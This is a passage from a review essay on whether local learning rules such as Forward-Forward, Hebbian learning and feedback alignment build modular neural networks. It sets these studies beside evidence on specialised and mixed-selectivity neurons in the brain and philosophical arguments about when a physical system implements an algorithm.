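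A neuron counted as part of a category's ensemble if its average activity for that category was more than twice the average for the other neurons in the layer. In the first layer of the digit networks, a typical ensemble contained 3.7% of the neurons under Forward-Forward and 8.6% under backpropagation on goodness. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 16.1% and 13.3%. Chance can't explain the ensembles, because only about 500 of the roughly 457,000 assignments of a neuron to an ensemble failed a test against shuffled activity.

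In networks trained with Forward-Forward, the ten digits had completely separate ensembles of neurons in the first layer. Pullovers, coats and shirts shared some neurons, as one might expect from their similar shapes. In all ten cases where Tosato and colleagues left one type of clothing out of training, that type still produced its own ensemble, with weaker activity.

Backpropagation also produced ensembles when it was used to train on goodness, so the objective seems to matter more than the learning rule. Theory also supports this. Tosato and colleagues cite a proof by Yang that, under fairly mild assumptions, optimising the Forward-Forward loss makes a single layer sparse.

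But the ordinary network differed from the other two in more than its objective. Its images contained no label, while theirs had a lit pixel that indicated the category. Some neurons in those two networks may have been part of an ensemble because they responded to that pixel, though the ones shared by pullovers and coats must have responded to something else. The networks also trained for different lengths of time. On digits, Forward-Forward ran for 1,200 passes through the data, backpropagation on goodness for 300 and ordinary backpropagation for 80. Tosato and colleagues also defined ensembles only in layers with a sparsity above about 0.5, which partly explains why the ordinary network had none.

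Sparsity alone doesn't produce separate ensembles. When Tosato and colleagues trained an ordinary network with an L1 penalty on activity, its first layer reached a sparsity of 0.97 on digits, higher than Forward-Forward's. Yet every pair of digits shared some neurons, even digits that look nothing alike. The published comparison doesn't include a network trained by backpropagation on the goodness objective, so it doesn't show whether the objective or the layer-by-layer training kept Forward-Forward's ensembles separate.

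The learning rule did affect the connections. In the second layer of the digit networks, about 69% of the Forward-Forward weights were positive, and a large negative bias (a constant added to each neuron's input, here −1.66 on average) kept most neurons silent. With backpropagation on goodness, the biases were near zero and the neurons fell into two groups, one with mostly positive weights and one with mostly negative. The two rules thus produced similar activity with different weights and biases, and a measure based on activity alone would miss the difference.

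None of this establishes functional modularity, because Tosato and colleagues didn't silence an ensemble to see whether the network then failed only on that ensemble's category. They did test how much information each code held about clothing categories missing from training, using a simple readout and images without label pixels. The dense code from ordinary backpropagation was less tidy but held the most information. Averaged over the ten missing categories, the readout recognised 88% of the images from that code, compared with 81% for backpropagation on goodness and 80% for the Forward-Forward network.

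### Mixing Hebbian learning with an error signal

Cao and colleagues changed the learning rule gradually in a two-layer linear network, using two settings. The first, γ, is the feedback strength. As γ approaches zero, contrastive Hebbian learning becomes gradient descent. A negative γ makes feedback inhibit the hidden layer, as in some predictive coding models. The second, η, controls how much of Oja's rule to add in the first layer. A negative η adds an anti-Hebbian rule instead.

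The network learned 15 properties of eight living things, such as whether they have roots or can fly. The items form a hierarchy in which plants divide into trees and flowers, animals divide into birds and fish, and each of these four groups has two members. Every item has its own input neuron, so the inputs for oak and pine are no more alike than the inputs for oak and salmon. If the 32 hidden neurons respond similarly to oak and pine, that similarity must come from the properties the network learned.

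| Rule | γ | η | Hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | near 0 | 0 | follows the hierarchy |
| Contrastive Hebbian | 1 | 0 | emphasises fine distinctions, such as oak and pine |
| Quasi-predictive coding | −1 | 0 | emphasises the broadest distinction, plants and animals |
| Strong Hebbian | near 0 | positive | no longer follows the hierarchy |
| Strong anti-Hebbian | near 0 | negative | separates only broad categories in the same training time |

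All of these rules except strong anti-Hebbian learning brought the training error to zero, so accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the differences.

The arithmetic of Oja's rule shows why strong Hebbian learning loses the hierarchy. When an item appears, a hidden neuron's activity equals its weight from that item's input neuron. Over eight equally common items, the average Hebbian change in the neuron's weight vector w is

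average Δw = (η/8)(1 − ‖w‖²)w

This change is parallel to w, so the rule stretches the vector until its length is 1 without changing its direction. The neuron therefore keeps the random preferences it started with. If η is large, the vector reaches length 1 before the error signal can shape the hidden layer. The output layer then learns the properties from a nearly random code, in which oak is about as different from pine as from salmon.

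The network's internal code affects what it infers from new facts. Cao and colleagues taught the trained network a new property of oaks and tested which other items it extended the property to. After training with gradient descent, its inferences followed the hierarchy, and it extended the property most strongly to pines. With γ = 1 and a slight anti-Hebbian term, the network had learned opposing patterns for closely related items, and its inferences did not follow the hierarchy.

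This task's design puts Hebbian learning at a disadvantage, because the rule learns from patterns in the input and these inputs had none. Cao and colleagues say that Hebbian learning could develop a hierarchical code if the inputs were hierarchical too, as pictures of trees and fish would be. Their result supports the narrower claim that, without an error signal, nothing makes the hidden layer follow the task's categories when these aren't visible in the input. They didn't measure modularity, and a code can follow the hierarchy perfectly even if every neuron responds to a mixture of all its levels.

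In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied whether linear networks learn to separate two kinds of information about an object: features such as size, shape and colour, and a signal unique to that object. Three two-valued features give eight objects. After four random examples, a part of the network that used only the features would have a 91% chance of having seen enough to handle the rest, whereas a part that relied on the individual signals would need all eight. Under gradient descent, networks without built-in modules never separated the two kinds of information. Networks with modules did, but only when the modules divided the inputs and outputs in exactly the right way. In an appendix, the researchers applied the learning rules of Cao and colleagues to the same problem and found that they learn the same underlying patterns as gradient descent,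 so the separation still has to come from the architecture.

### When a Hebbian step makes the difference

The best case for a local rule comes from Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*. They trained the same architecture with and without a Hebbian step after each gradient update. Each input consisted of an image of a blurred blob and a signal indicating the current task. In one task, the answer depended on the blob's horizontal position, and in the other, on its vertical position.

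With plain gradient descent, when the two tasks alternated at random, about 20% of the hidden neurons became specific to one task or the other, and the network learned both tasks. When all the examples of one task came before those of the other, no task-specific neurons formed, and the network forgot the first task. Adding the Hebbian step, which again used Oja's rule, produced task-specific neurons even with this ordering and prevented the forgetting.

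The step works because Oja's rule pulls a neuron's weights toward the direction in which the input varies most, and the task signal is the largest source of that variation. This gives the connections from the two task signals opposite signs. If their weights are 1 and −1, the neuron receives an extra input of 1 during the first task and −1 during the second. If the −1 pushes the neuron's total input below zero, ReLU sets its output to zero, and training on the second task doesn't change its connections. Flesch and colleagues got the same protection by setting these weights by hand.

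Here the local rule did build specialised neurons, which gradient descent alone had failed to do from the same data in the same order. But mixing the two tasks produced specialised neurons organised in the same way, without any Hebbian learning. The Hebbian step also needed careful tuning, and the network forgot more as each block of training got longer, though even with blocks twice as long it remembered more than the network without the step. The local rule therefore made up for an unhelpful order of examples. This could matter a great deal for animals, which can't shuffle their experiences, but much less for engineers, who can shuffle their training examples.

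In *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*, Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023) trained 120 networks with Hebbian connections to recognise whether a pattern had appeared five steps earlier. They grouped the 120 hidden neurons by how closely their activity rose and fell together. During training, the number of groups fell, while the modularity score and accuracy rose. But they trained no networks with another rule for comparison, so the task, rather than the Hebbian rule, could have caused the rise in modularity. Late in training, the more modular networks were less accurate. Gu and colleagues suggest that very strong grouping may reduce how much a network can represent.

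### Changing the weights that carry the error back

Feedback alignment changes a smaller part of the procedure, the weights that carry the error backward. In *Biological Plausibility and Representational Alignment of Feedback Alignment in Convolutional Networks*, Lance and Kieu (2026) trained one architecture, with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, on CIFAR-10 with five versions of these weights. Every version started from the same random seed. The similarity scores in the table compare each network, layer by layer, with the one trained by backpropagation.

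| Feedback weights | Test accuracy | Similarity, first layer | Similarity, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored (backpropagation) | 75.8% | | |
| Random, fully connected | 35.8% | 0.60 | 0.09 in the last |
| Random, convolutional | 40.1% | 0.72 | 0.06 in the last |
| Random sizes, signs copied from the forward weights | 74.3% | 0.99 | 0.94 in the second, 0.75–0.87 after that |
| Signs and overall strength copied | 75.7% | 0.99 | 0.93 in the second, 0.75–0.87 after that |

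Copying the signs of the forward weights closed almost all of the accuracy gap and made the network's internal activity much more like that of a network trained with backpropagation. With fixed random feedback, the share of feedback weights whose signs matched the forward weights stayed near 50%, the level of chance. Lance and Kieu conclude that the improved versions work by approximating backpropagation's solution, but bring back part of the weight transport problem.

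This supports the view that successful local rules behave like gradient descent, but it says less about modularity than the high scores suggest. The scores come from linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For two tables of activity, X and Y, with one row per image, one column per neuron and each column's average set to zero, it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If Y is a rotated copy of X, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the score is 1. CKA would therefore call the tidy code for brightness and pitch identical to its rotated version, the scaled sum and difference, although only the tidy one is modular.

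Two networks can have nearly the same code by CKA but divide it among their channels differently, and Lance and Kieu's pictures suggest that this matters. For each network, they found the three channels (filters applied across the whole image) in the second convolutional layer that contributed most to classifying dogs, then the nine test images that activated each channel most. For backpropagation, the images included small white dogs and dogs with distinctive fur. The network that copied only signs also had channels for small dogs and puppies. But the channels in the network that copied both signs and strength responded most to birds, ships and planes, despite its CKA similarity score of 0.93 in that layer.

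Lance and Kieu also ran each version from only one seed. They didn't compare two backpropagation networks with different starting weights, which would have shown how high a score to expect when the learning rule stays the same. The networks with random feedback performed so badly that their unusual codes may reflect poor learning more than a different kind of organisation.

Judging by the CKA scores that Tosato and colleagues also computed, the objective and the rule both seem to affect the code, in proportions that vary by layer and task. In the second layer, backpropagation on goodness always produced a code closer to Forward-Forward's than to ordinary backpropagation's. In the first layer, its code was closer to Forward-Forward's on digits (0.79 against 0.62) but closer to ordinary backpropagation's on CIFAR-10 (0.65 against 0.46).

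In comparisons with the brain, a learning rule might similarly score well because it changed a network's early layers less, without having built anything brain-like. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) reports that training on labels made networks less like the early visual cortex under every rule. Backpropagation reduced the resemblance most, while two local rules, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, preserved more of it. However, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that networks with random weights can resemble this area more than networks trained by backpropagation do.

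### Recognising a rule from its traces

If two learning rules produced the same networks, nobody could tell from a network's internals which rule had trained it. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) tested whether the rule can be identified, using 1,056 networks of ten architectures trained on four image and sound tasks. Each network learned by gradient descent with momentum, Adam, feedback alignment, or information alignment, in which the feedback weights also learn, partly by a Hebbian rule.

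Nayebi and colleagues recorded summary statistics for each layer during training, such as the mean, median and spread of the weights and of the neurons' activities. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right more than 99% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A linear classifier was right only 42% to 77% of the time, depending on the rule. The random forest stayed nearly as accurate on architectures it hadn't seen. It also easily separated momentum from information alignment, even though the two rules reached similar accuracy on ImageNet.

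To find out what neuroscientists should record, Nayebi and colleagues simulated noisy measurements of a small sample of neurons or connections. They then tested whether the classifier could tell feedback alignment from information alignment. With the most noise and the smallest sample, about 0.003% of the units, it scored 82% from activities but only 52% from weights, where chance was 50%. Recording from a few hundred neurons at times spread widely across learning might therefore be enough to identify a rule.

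The result weakens the claim that all successful rules amount to the same thing, but the classifier detects even small differences between rules. It could also distinguish Adam from momentum, which both follow the backpropagation gradient and differ in how they turn it into steps. The weight statistics also can't reveal modules, because shuffling the weights within a layer would leave their mean, median and spread unchanged but destroy any clusters. Nayebi and colleagues left out pure Hebbian learning because it would fail to train networks this deep, so the study doesn't cover the rules for which the modularity claim is strongest.

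### Single-concept neurons from Forward-Forward

The strongest recent claim for local learning is that it produces neurons that each respond to one concept. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that the brain's selective neurons come from local, layer-by-layer learning, and that a similar algorithm should produce similar neurons.

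The method divides each layer into groups of neurons, one for each broad category. Each group learns to respond strongly to the sum of two inputs from its own category and weakly to the sum of one input from its own category and one from another. As in the original Forward-Forward algorithm, each layer learns separately. The groups share no weights, so together they form a set of small networks side by side.

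Tang and colleagues trained three-layer modules on the internal activity of CLIP, a model that links images with text. They found the 20 images that most activated each neuron and kept the neurons whose images were most similar. A language model described the images, proposed a single concept that explained them, and judged whether each description contained that concept. For 430 selected neurons, it found the concept in an average of 82.9% of the descriptions. A second language model gave 82.4%.

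The concepts also seemed to become more abstract with depth. A first-layer neuron responded to eggnog. A second-layer neuron responded to chains, knots, padlocks and necklaces, which all fasten or link things. A third-layer neuron responded to water in the background, whatever was in front of it. These are chosen examples, and Tang and colleagues don't report a score for abstraction.

The scores can't show that the local rule made the neurons selective. Tang and colleagues chose neurons whose top images already resembled one another, so a high score was likely. They didn't apply the same selection and scoring to a module trained by backpropagation or to an untrained one. CLIP itself learned by backpropagation, and much of the selectivity could already be present in the activity the module receives.

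Tang and colleagues assigned the groups by hand, using ten categories for one data set and about 300 for the other, so the structure didn't emerge from learning either. With ten equal groups and no connections between them, Newman's Q for the module's own neurons would be 0.9 before training began. The fair control would be a module with the same separate groups, trained by backpropagation on the same pairs.

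Tang and colleagues also trained whole networks from scratch with their method, and these reached 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.6% for the original Forward-Forward and 87.9% for backpropagation. Their method nearly matched backpropagation on handwritten digits (98.4% against 98.8%) but was well behind on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories (49.9% against 65.9%). The 430 scored neurons don't come from these classifiers, so the study doesn't show that one network can have both this accuracy and the selective neurons.

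### What each study compared

None of these studies measured structural modularity as an outcome of changing the rule. Tosato and colleagues came closest by examining the signs of the connections, but they didn't test whether the connections formed groups. Gu and colleagues looked for groups only in the neurons' activity. Ramavarapu and colleagues' spiking networks learn connections that are dense inside modules and sparse between them, but the modules are assigned in advance. Tosato and colleagues' three models are ordinary layered networks, so comparing their weights with shuffled copies would be a simple next step.

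| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosato and colleagues | rule and objective | hidden layer sizes, image data | sparsity, category ensembles, signs of weights |
| Cao and colleagues | feedback strength, amount of Hebbian learning | linear network, hierarchical task | course of learning, similarity between items |
| Jarvis and colleagues | built-in modules, structure of the data | linear networks, mainly gradient descent | separation of the two kinds of information |
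| Flesch and colleagues | Hebbian step, order of tasks | architecture and the two tasks | task-specific neurons, forgetting |
| Gu and colleagues | stage of training | Hebbian network and task | groups of neurons with correlated activity |
| Lance and Kieu | feedback weights | architecture, images, random seed | accuracy, CKA, images that activate each channel |
| Nayebi and colleagues | rule, architecture, task, training settings | the statistics recorded | how well a classifier identifies the rule |
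| Tang and colleagues | training method, for accuracy only | image data sets | accuracy, single-concept scores without a control |

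## How modular the brain is at the level of single neurons

Part of the case for local learning is that the brain's synapses appear to learn locally and its parts specialise. But that specialisation is clearest in large regions, each with a huge number of neurons. Many neurons within a region respond to several variables at once, so the brain may be functionally modular at the scale of regions without being representationally modular at the scale of single neurons.

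### Specialised regions

Human visual cortex has areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* (2026) describes these responses as among the most robust findings in cognitive neuroscience. Brain damage provides the kind of evidence a lesion test requires. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise objects, and a few patients show the reverse. A stroke in the left hemisphere can take away much of a person's language but leave other kinds of reasoning largely intact.

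Researchers might find face areas partly because they look for them. To avoid this, Khosla and Wehbe (*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, 2026) trained artificial networks to predict activity in people's visual cortex from pictures, without giving the networks any categories. Some units still became detectors for faces or words.

Brain scans can't show what single neurons do, because each point in a scan combines the activity of many thousands of them. The areas also have finer divisions. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (2026) reports separate clusters for different body parts inside the body area, and clusters inside the face area that are tuned to features other than faces. In macaques, *Heterogeneous Redistribution of Facial Subcategory Information Within and Outside the Face-Selective Domain*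 (2018) found that the activity distinguishing faces from other things formed a cluster, but activity distinguishing one face or viewing angle from another extended beyond it.

### Neurons that carry one variable

Single neurons can be selective too. In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel described neurons in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle. The entorhinal cortex, which helps animals navigate, has neurons that fire when the head points in a particular direction and others that fire when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object. It also has grid cells, which fire at places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor.

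Grid cells come in groups. Cells in the same group share a lattice, shifted by different amounts, and each group has its own lattice. Dorrell and colleagues explain this grouping in the same way they explain why their recurrent networks separate two oscillations. Current models build each lattice from a set of spatial frequencies, and the frequencies in different groups are not whole-number multiples of one another, so the most efficient code keeps them in separate neurons.

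The claim is more controversial for the frontal cortex, which is involved in decisions. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a 2019 *Nature* study and a supporting 2021 study that found distinct groups of neurons in rats, tuned to variables such as confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, a statistician and neuroscientist at Columbia University, objects that researchers studying specialised neurons typically lower a single electrode into the brain, which can miss quieter neighbouring neurons that respond to a range of things.

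The same brain area can contain both specialized neurons and neurons that respond to combinations of variables. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) describes recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys comparing two numbers. Some neurons responded to just one variable (a number, its place in the sequence, or the decision), and others responded to combinations of these.

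Finding groups of similar neurons doesn't show that each neuron carries only one variable. In the mixed code for brightness and pitch, for example, the neurons form two clear categories, but every neuron carries both variables. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) distinguish mixed neurons that fall into categories from those that don't.

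### Why mixed neurons can be useful

The standard argument for mixed selectivity comes from *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013). It concerns a simple readout neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and responds if the total is above a threshold. This neuron can solve more tasks when it receives signals from more kinds of mixed neuron.

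Suppose neuron a is active for a bright light but not a dim one, neuron b is active for a high tone but not a low one, and the readout should respond when exactly one of them is active. As with the shopper's choice of banana, the readout can't do this by comparing a weighted sum of the two signals with a threshold. With weights w₁ and w₂, the sum is w₁ or w₂ when the readout should respond, and 0 or w₁ + w₂ when it shouldn't. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂, so the first two sums can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it.

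A third neuron, n, that is active only for a bright light with a high tone solves the problem.

| Light | Tone | a | b | n | a + b − 2n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dim | low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bright | low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dim | high | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bright | high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mixing has to be nonlinear. A neuron whose activity is a + b would add nothing, because the readout can already compute that sum. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) notes that researchers have found only marginal evidence of linear mixing in real neurons.

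The advantage grows quickly with the number of variables. Two variables with two values each have four combinations, and there are 16 ways to sort these into "respond" and "don't respond". A readout from single-variable neurons can produce 14 of them. With four such variables, there are 65,536 ways, and the same kind of readout can produce only 1,882, or about 3%. A readout from neurons that mix the variables nonlinearly could produce all of them, given enough different mixtures.

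Rigotti and colleagues tested the idea on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, they showed that nonlinear mixing raises the dimensionality of the population's activity, the number of independent directions in which it varies. The Transmitter reports that in earlier work from the laboratory of Stefano Fusi, a co-author of Rigotti's 2013 paper, dimensionality fell when monkeys made a mistake. This suggests that the extra dimensions matter for behaviour, though a lapse of attention could cause both the mistake and the drop in dimensionality.

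Mixing can also make it harder to generalise. If a readout learns to tell bright from dim using only low tones, a neuron that responds only to brightness lets it do the same for high tones without further training. This fails if every neuron responds to just one combination of light and tone, because the neurons that respond to high tones were not active during training. A population can avoid much of this problem by keeping strong signals for single variables and adding weaker nonlinear mixtures.

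### A map of the whole mouse brain

Much of the disagreement came from comparing different animals, brain regions and tasks. Twelve laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory consortium trained mice on the same task and recorded from almost everywhere in the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson et al., 2025) reports the results from 139 mice, recorded with 699 probes across 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, some of which combined signals from several neurons, and strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons.

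On each trial, a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct choice earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second delay. The pattern was sometimes faint or absent. For most of the session, it appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, then the favoured side switched without warning. Mice could therefore use both what they saw and where they expected the pattern to appear.

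Angelaki and colleagues tested whether each neuron's activity differed between patterns on the left and patterns on the right when the mouse's choice and the other task variables were the same. They found a difference in only 0.5% of neurons. Even in the visual cortex, the share was at most about 10%, perhaps because many neurons there respond to other parts of the visual field. The activity of about 4% of neurons was related to the mouse's choice. Signals related to the coming movement and to the reward appeared almost everywhere in the brain.

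This suggests that functions are less confined to particular regions than the face area implies. But a signal can be present in a region that the animal doesn't rely on for the task, just as probes of an artificial network can find information that the network never uses. Angelaki and colleagues also note that other researchers have silenced regions that seemed to be involved in a decision, sometimes with little effect on behaviour. Other regions may have been able to do the same job.

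### Do neurons fall into categories?

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used the consortium's recordings to test whether neurons in the same region form distinct groups. For each of 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions, they estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables: the side and contrast of the pattern, the block, the choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. They then represented each neuron as a point in an eight-dimensional space.

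They then used k-means to divide each region's points into clusters and scored how compact and separate the clusters were. Because a single elongated cloud of points can also score well when split in half, they compared each region with artificial data that had the same number of neurons, averages and correlations but came from one continuous cloud. This serves the same purpose as comparing a network's n-cut with those of its shuffled copies.

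Only the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary touch area were significantly more clustered than the artificial data. Clustering weakened from the sensory end of the cortex to the cognitive end, with a rank correlation of −0.63. Even the visual area had a cluster of neurons that responded to a combination of side, contrast and choice rather than to a single variable.

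Posani and colleagues did find clusters when they pooled neurons from several regions that had shown none individually. The pooled neurons were clustered in two of four larger divisions of the cortex and across the cortex as a whole. Regions more strongly connected to each other also tended to have more similar average responses (a correlation of 0.45). In a press release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares the result to a map of voters in which neighbourhoods have clear leanings but each contains a mix of opinions. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

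Posani and colleagues also tested how many tasks a simple readout could solve from each region. They took 16 combinations of four variables, merged those that a region didn't distinguish, and divided the resulting set into two groups in many arbitrary ways. In almost every region, the readout could learn more than 90% of these divisions with at least 65% accuracy. This fits the argument for mixed selectivity. But the readout did about as well in the clustered sensory areas as in the others, so moderate clustering doesn't seem to prevent flexible readout. Neurons within a cluster still differed from one another, which may have been enough to allow it.

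*Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* (2025) found a similar but weaker trend, also in the mouse visual system. Image features best predicted the activity of 39.6% of units in the primary visual area, but only 21.3% in one higher area. The share driven by both the image and the animal's behaviour rose from 7.7% to 18.6%.

The findings of Posani and colleagues don't necessarily contradict the 2019 study of rats. Posani and colleagues modelled their artificial data on the rat study's statistical test, so the choice of test is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But the tasks differed, and the eight variables for the mice didn't include confidence. The model using those variables also accounted for only about 16% of the variation in each neuron's activity, on average. Some of the rest is noise, but some could reflect unmeasured variables.

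The mice also performed only one task, a fairly simple one on which they were highly trained. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that several complex tasks might reveal more clusters, as they do in some artificial networks. In Johnston and Fusi's simulations, for example, modules formed for context-dependent tasks when the input was low-dimensional.

A harder task can also show that a group of neurons specialises in an operation rather than a variable. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* describes a 2026 experiment by Osako and colleagues in which mice judged whether two tones were the same. One group of prefrontal neurons held the first tone in memory until the second one played, then held the planned action. The group has a distinct function, short-term storage, but its neurons carry different variables at different times. They would count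 as mixed on a score for representational modularity, although an engineer might consider a reusable memory an excellent module.

### Grid cells near rewards

Even the same type of neuron can carry information about several things in one experiment and only one in another. In 2019, two teams studied how grid cells respond when certain places contain rewards. Butler and colleagues found that the cells' lattice of firing locations rotated but still carried information only about the animal's position. Boccara and colleagues found that the lattice warped toward the rewards, so the cells carried information about both position and reward.

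An earlier theory, which predicted separate neurons for statistically independent variables, couldn't explain the difference because position and reward were related in both experiments. Dorrell and colleagues' theorem depends instead on which extreme combinations of the variables can occur. Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed throughout the day, so an animal in an unrewarded corner never had a reward beside it. Butler's team alternated between fixed rewards and periods when animals searched for randomly placed ones. Some places were still much more likely to contain a reward, but every combination of position and reward was possible.

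Dorrell and colleagues tested this explanation with recurrent networks that moved through simulated rooms and had to output their position and their displacement from a reward. As in the theory, training penalized energy use, and the neurons' activity could not be negative. Some rooms had rewards in random places, and the others had them in one of two fixed places. As long as some rooms had random rewards, separate neurons encoded position and displacement from the reward, but when every room had fixed rewards, individual neurons encoded both.

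Dorrell and colleagues devised this explanation after both results were known, and the two experiments may have differed in other ways that matter. A direct test would repeat Boccara's experiment with some periods of random rewards added. If the theory is right, the lattice should stop warping. The random periods couldn't be too rare, since very unlikely combinations don't affect codes that tolerate small errors.

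Energy costs wouldn't explain every mixed neuron in the entorhinal cortex either. Dorrell and colleagues accept that some neurons there really do combine position with velocity, a combination the grid system needs to track the animal's position as it moves.

### What the brain says about local rules

Genes and wiring could account for the face and language areas, as they could for the visual cortex as a whole, so these areas are weak evidence that local learning builds modules. Gradient descent can also produce similar specialisation. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) describes an artificial network that learned to tell images apart without category labels and still developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. The 2026 study of category selectivity argues that such units are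 selective in a different way from the corresponding brain areas.

The mixed neurons are a more serious problem for the argument. If the cortex learns by local rules, those rules leave many of its neurons responding to several variables. Hebbian learning may contribute to the mixing. A network with random connections already produces mixed neurons, but Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity seen in PFC*, found that random connections only partly explained the pattern of selectivity recorded in monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Rewiring the network by a Hebbian-inspired rule reproduced that pattern. This shows that a Hebbian process is compatible with realistic mixing, though it doesn't prove that the monkeys' neurons learned that way.

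If supporters of local learning discount the cortex's mixed neurons because the cortex doesn't use a purely Hebbian rule, they would also have to discount its specialised neurons as evidence for Hebbian learning.

Posani and colleagues suggest that primary sensory areas inherit their clusters from the structure of their inputs, so the clusters may not be evidence for local rules. To separate the effect of learning from that of inputs and wiring, researchers would need to follow the same neurons while an animal learns. The mice in the brain-wide map had already learned their task, so those recordings can't show whether learning made the neurons more mixed or less.

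## Matching an algorithm to the network that carries it out

Many neurons in the cortex respond to several variables at once, so neuroscientists often can't say what quantity a given neuron stores. Interpretability researchers have the same trouble with artificial networks. This would be a serious obstacle if a network had to keep each of an algorithm's variables in a separate part in order to carry out the algorithm. Whether it has to do so depends on what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm, which philosophers were already debating in the 1980s.

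### Marr's three levels

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, such as adding two numbers. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, such as adding the digits column by column and carrying. The implementation level is the physical machinery, which could be transistors, neurons or a child with a pencil. Several algorithms can usually solve the same problem; the child could also count up from the larger number, for example. The same algorithm can also run on very different machinery.

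Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, so they know everything about it at the lowest level. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that this knowledge rarely helps them understand what the network does. Interpretability researchers therefore look for a description at the algorithmic level, and they need a way to check that the description fits the weights.

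Learning rules and structural modules both belong to the implementation level, so two learning rules could produce networks that are organised very differently but run the same algorithm.

### Putnam's rock

On a simple account, a physical system implements an algorithm if its states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that, whenever the system moves from one state to the next, the algorithm moves between the matching states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this account is worthless, because a rock would implement every program if the mapping could be chosen freely. Chalmers sets out this argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

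Putnam's example uses a rock and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07, and its exact physical state never repeats because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep disturbing it. We can label its states in the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇. If we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine does. The same trick works for any machine that takes no input, because we can list the states it would go through and assign those labels to the rock's states in order.

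Chalmers replies that an algorithm determines what would have happened under other conditions, so a real implementation has to match it under those conditions too. The labels fit only what happened to the rock in those seven minutes. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state with no label. If the machine has further states, C and D, that didn't come up in this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

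Chalmers shows that this requirement isn't enough by itself, because a rock containing a clock and a dial would implement every machine that takes no inputs. The clock reliably steps through a sequence of states. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, and its spare positions provide starting points for the machine's states that didn't come up in that sequence.

Allowing inputs helps, but a simple machine can still count as carrying out a more complex algorithm. For example, one machine might output 0 for every number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a record of its past inputs, a suitable mapping makes it count as testing for primes.

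These mappings are a problem because they treat the system's whole state as a single unit. Chalmers therefore divides the state into components, each with its own set of values, and requires a separate physical region for each component. The system must respond correctly to every combination of values, including those that never occur in practice. It could still meet this requirement without carrying out the algorithm if every region kept a record of all the regions, but with three regions the record would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, so no real system could do this.

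The reply needs the separate regions because, as Chalmers explains, someone could otherwise define each component as an arbitrary pattern across the whole system, and the extra structure would disappear. Requiring separate regions comes close to requiring modules. But Chalmers suspects that the condition is too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves its values from place to place and still runs its program. Some weaker kind of independence between components might be enough.

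In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) rejects the appeal to what would have happened. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that every open physical system implements the trace of a program, meaning the states the program goes through in one run over a limited time. A trace is of little use for interpretability because it can't be used to predict what a network will do with a new input. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* compares the rock to a list of whole numbers, where number N stands for step N of the program. Such a mapping only lists the steps, so someone has to run the program before they can write the mapping down.

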